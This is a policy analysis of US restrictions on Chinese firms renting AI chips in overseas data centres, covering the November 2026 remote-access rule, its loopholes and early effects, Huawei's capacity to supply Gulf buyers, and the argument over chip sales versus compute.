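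Rented chips matter more for advanced models than their share of the total suggests, because they are often newer than the chips in China and data-centre companies install them in larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up about a third of the compute that Chinese developers could use to train frontier models. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for their latest models, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The United States bans Blackwell exports to China, so if those companies used Blackwells, they must have rented them or bought smuggled ones.

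Most of the known rented compute is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk found that three sites there, including DayOne's Nusajaya data centre, have about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at places linked to Chinese tenants. The Johor sites and one in Batam, Indonesia, together added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026.

The chips that Chinese companies rent abroad make up about 3% of the world's stock, so counting chips by user instead of location would raise China's share from about 10% to 13%. Ordinary commercial sales to Southeast Asia are therefore the exports that have helped China most.

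Even so, China's share of world compute would probably fall in 2027. If the world adds 1.5 to 2.5 times as much compute that year as in 2026, it will have roughly 100 to 130 million H100-equivalents by year's end. The 8.8 million that the Institute for Progress forecasts for China would be 7% to 9% of that. Without remote access, China would have 6 million, or about 5% to 6%.

In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) made a serious case for leaving the rental market alone. It suggested that unregulated cloud access might serve American interests by letting the US government see what Chinese companies were doing, keeping customers for American technology, and preserving leverage for later. The visibility seems doubtful if cloud companies did not have to report their Chinese customers. The leverage was real, because a cloud company can cut off access to a rented chip at once, while the US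 government has no control over a smuggled one.

### The rule of November 2026

The United States used that leverage on 19 November 2026, when a rule on remote access took effect. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by using data centres in third countries. BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote it.

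A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the site will provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of compute, or about 760 H100s (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The limit covers all of a provider's linked sites together, so a customer cannot avoid it by renting 500 chips in each of several connected buildings. It also applies to companies based elsewhere that have a Chinese parent.

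The rule leaves much of the customer checking to suppliers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Companies that train models on behalf of Chinese firms also count. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, which BIS will decide case by case.

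The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers headquartered in America are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. The UAE is not among the five, but shipments there already required a licence before the rule. The limit on serving Chinese customers applies worldwide, so it should cover G42's data centres in Abu Dhabi as well as DayOne's in Johor. In the same document, BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule, 18 months after the administration announced that it would.

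There are several ways in which the new rule could turn out weaker than it looks:

- Chips that only run "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which videos to show, need no licence. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If BIS accepted that most of those chips recommended videos, much of the largest known group of rented chips could escape the limit.
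- The rule does not currently cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.
- BIS may lack the legal authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise companies that export rules did not cover computing services, because the provider sends no goods to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill to give it such authority, which suggests that it thought it needed one.
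- The Commerce Department has to enforce a rule that other parts of the government wrote. Critics already accuse it of acting too slowly against Megaspeed, which is under criminal investigation.

ChinaTalk modelled how the rule would affect the compute that China can use for frontier training. In its model, each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops would, by the end of 2028, delay China by a little over a month in reaching a given level of compute. At that rate, the rule would have to stop about half of China's rented compute to cause the six-month delay in the article's title.

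A six-month setback in compute sets capability back by less than six months, because better algorithms keep improving models while the supply of chips catches up. If each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months, as the Institute for Progress estimates, losing a third of their compute would put Chinese developers only about two months further behind. Two more months would still add substantially to a lead that now averages about seven months.

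### The first effects

Some Chinese developers expect much longer delays than that average. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, says that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. A person familiar with the company said that data centres in China could not make up the loss. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027. Z.AI's next large model is also late, though one source put that down partly to American companies getting better at blocking distillation.

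In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that measures against distillation slow updates to existing models because they affect the later stages of training. He said limits on rented chips do more harm to the long first stage, when developers build an entirely new model.

Bankers and companies have also reacted quickly. Bankers are reconsidering whether to finance Nvidia chips that Aolani Cloud, a Singaporean company, planned to rent to ByteDance, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule. Even before the rule, Oracle had cancelled a reported plan to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent, and Nvidia had told cloud companies that at least 51% of their new business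 must come from customers outside China.

Chinese companies are also looking for alternatives. Moonshot has tried to rent chips in Europe. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and computing services in 2027, but may now move up to half of that to Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report summarised in Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. All three are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule before settling on an amount.

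Three weeks is too short to tell whether the rule works. The delays are forecasts from unnamed people, some of whom may want to influence American policy. But the companies' plans show how much they relied on foreign data centres, and Tencent now expects to spend less in total in 2027 than in 2026. It apparently cannot replace all the Nvidia compute with Chinese chips.

### Could Huawei supply the Gulf?

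Huawei is the obvious alternative supplier for a country that the United States turns down. It already sells telecoms equipment in the Gulf and has run a group of cloud data centres in Riyadh since 2023, so it would start with existing customers. G42 also used Huawei equipment, but removed it to satisfy the US government.

China's problem is producing enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia's output to equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei's would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, of 1% to 2% of American output.

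The Gulf orders, converted at 2.5 H100s per chip, show what Huawei could and could not replace:

| Gulf order | H100-equivalents | Compared with Huawei's output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humain's first order | 45,000 | 5% |
| Approval for G42, or for Humain | 87,500 | 10% |
| G42's fifth of the UAE quota, one year | 250,000 | 28% |
| Full UAE quota, one year | 1.25 million | 142% |
| Full Abu Dhabi campus | 6.25 million | about seven years of output |

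Huawei could supply Humain's first data centre if the Chinese government wanted a showcase abroad, but not the UAE's whole quota, even if it sold no chips in China. Peak speed also overstates how much computing Huawei could supply, because its software is less mature and gets less useful work out of each chip.

China has few chips to spare. Its chip designers will together supply at most 3.5 million chips in 2026, while Chinese demand is well over 5 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. About a million of these chips come from factories abroad. The November rule makes those harder to get, because it also closes a route through which foreign manufacturers made chips for Chinese designers. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause some shipments.

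Mowshowitz concluded in 2025 that, because of this shortage, any chip China sent to the Gulf would be one fewer for its own developers. If the US blocked a sale to Riyadh and Huawei supplied 100,000 H100-equivalents instead, Nvidia would lose the sale, but China would have 100,000 fewer at home. The restrictions on remote access make such exports even less attractive for China, since its companies now need more domestic chips.

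The shortage may ease because Chinese factories are making more high-bandwidth memory, the part that limits how many chips Huawei can produce. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, and Epoch expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. But Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, so Epoch still expects Huawei's to be three to four years behind until at least 2030.

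Buyers who only want to run models might not mind a lower peak speed, because memory speed can matter more to them. If Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch assumes, it offers about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's $40,000 B300. A Gulf government that wanted to run free Chinese models for its own offices could find the Huawei chip good enough. The threat to buy Chinese chips is weak now but could be more credible by the end of the decade, at least for running models.

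### Chips sold or compute held

Much of the argument over exports is about what it means to lead in AI. Sacks and Jensen Huang judge leadership by whose technology the world uses, while their critics judge it by who has the computing power.

The best argument for market share concerns software. A chip's usefulness depends on the programs written for it, and Nvidia's strength owes a lot to CUDA, which most AI developers already use. Each developer who switches to Huawei has to fix problems and write new code, which makes Huawei's chips more useful to the next customer. DeepSeek has already published the code it uses to run one of its models on Huawei chips. If developers in enough countries did similar work, Huawei could become a serious competitor to Nvidia even with slower chips. By then the United States would have lost both the sales and the power to withhold supplies.

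There is some evidence for this in China. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, told AFP the new restrictions could be "an accelerator" for domestic chips. But the limits on China give Chinese companies this incentive to favor domestic chips whether or not the United States sells chips to Abu Dhabi. For exports to allies, the software argument depends on how many foreign customers Huawei could win, and for the next few years it will have too few chips to win many.

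While memory is in short supply, refusing chip exports to the Gulf would not reduce Nvidia's market share much either. The full UAE quota is about 5% of the compute Nvidia will make in 2026, and American companies would probably buy most of those chips instead.

The other side's best argument is that an H100 can't train an American model while it is training a Chinese one, whatever its brand. Anthropic believes that Chinese developers have world-class talent and that a lack of compute holds them back. Anthropic competes with those developers and Nvidia profits from selling chips, so neither is neutral. Moonshot's expected delay is more convincing evidence because the expectation comes from inside a Chinese company that is about to lose compute.

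Yet a 16-fold advantage in compute has put American models only about six months ahead, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese models have also found many users abroad. *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (Shah, 2025) reports on a study by OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Free Chinese models' share of the text it processed rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to almost 30% at its peak in 2025, and averaged 13% over the year. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare models, and the study leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly, so the figures overstate China's share of all AI use.

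The popularity of Chinese models is also a problem for Sacks's view. Many of them can run on Nvidia hardware, so selling a country American chips does not ensure that it uses American AI. The American export programme bundles chips with models to address this. But Mowshowitz notes that a customer can often switch models by changing a few lines of code. The bundle's effect would then be short-lived unless the American model was also better or cheaper.

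In the Gulf, the United States can mostly sell Nvidia's chips while keeping compute from China. American companies would use most of the chips, and China gains nothing if the safeguards hold. Doing both is harder in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies have been the biggest customers of AI data centres. One data-centre group in Singapore told the Financial Times that it was difficult to find enough other customers outside the United States. Once American buyers no longer take every spare chip, keeping compute from China will mean selling fewer chips in Johor, Malaysia.
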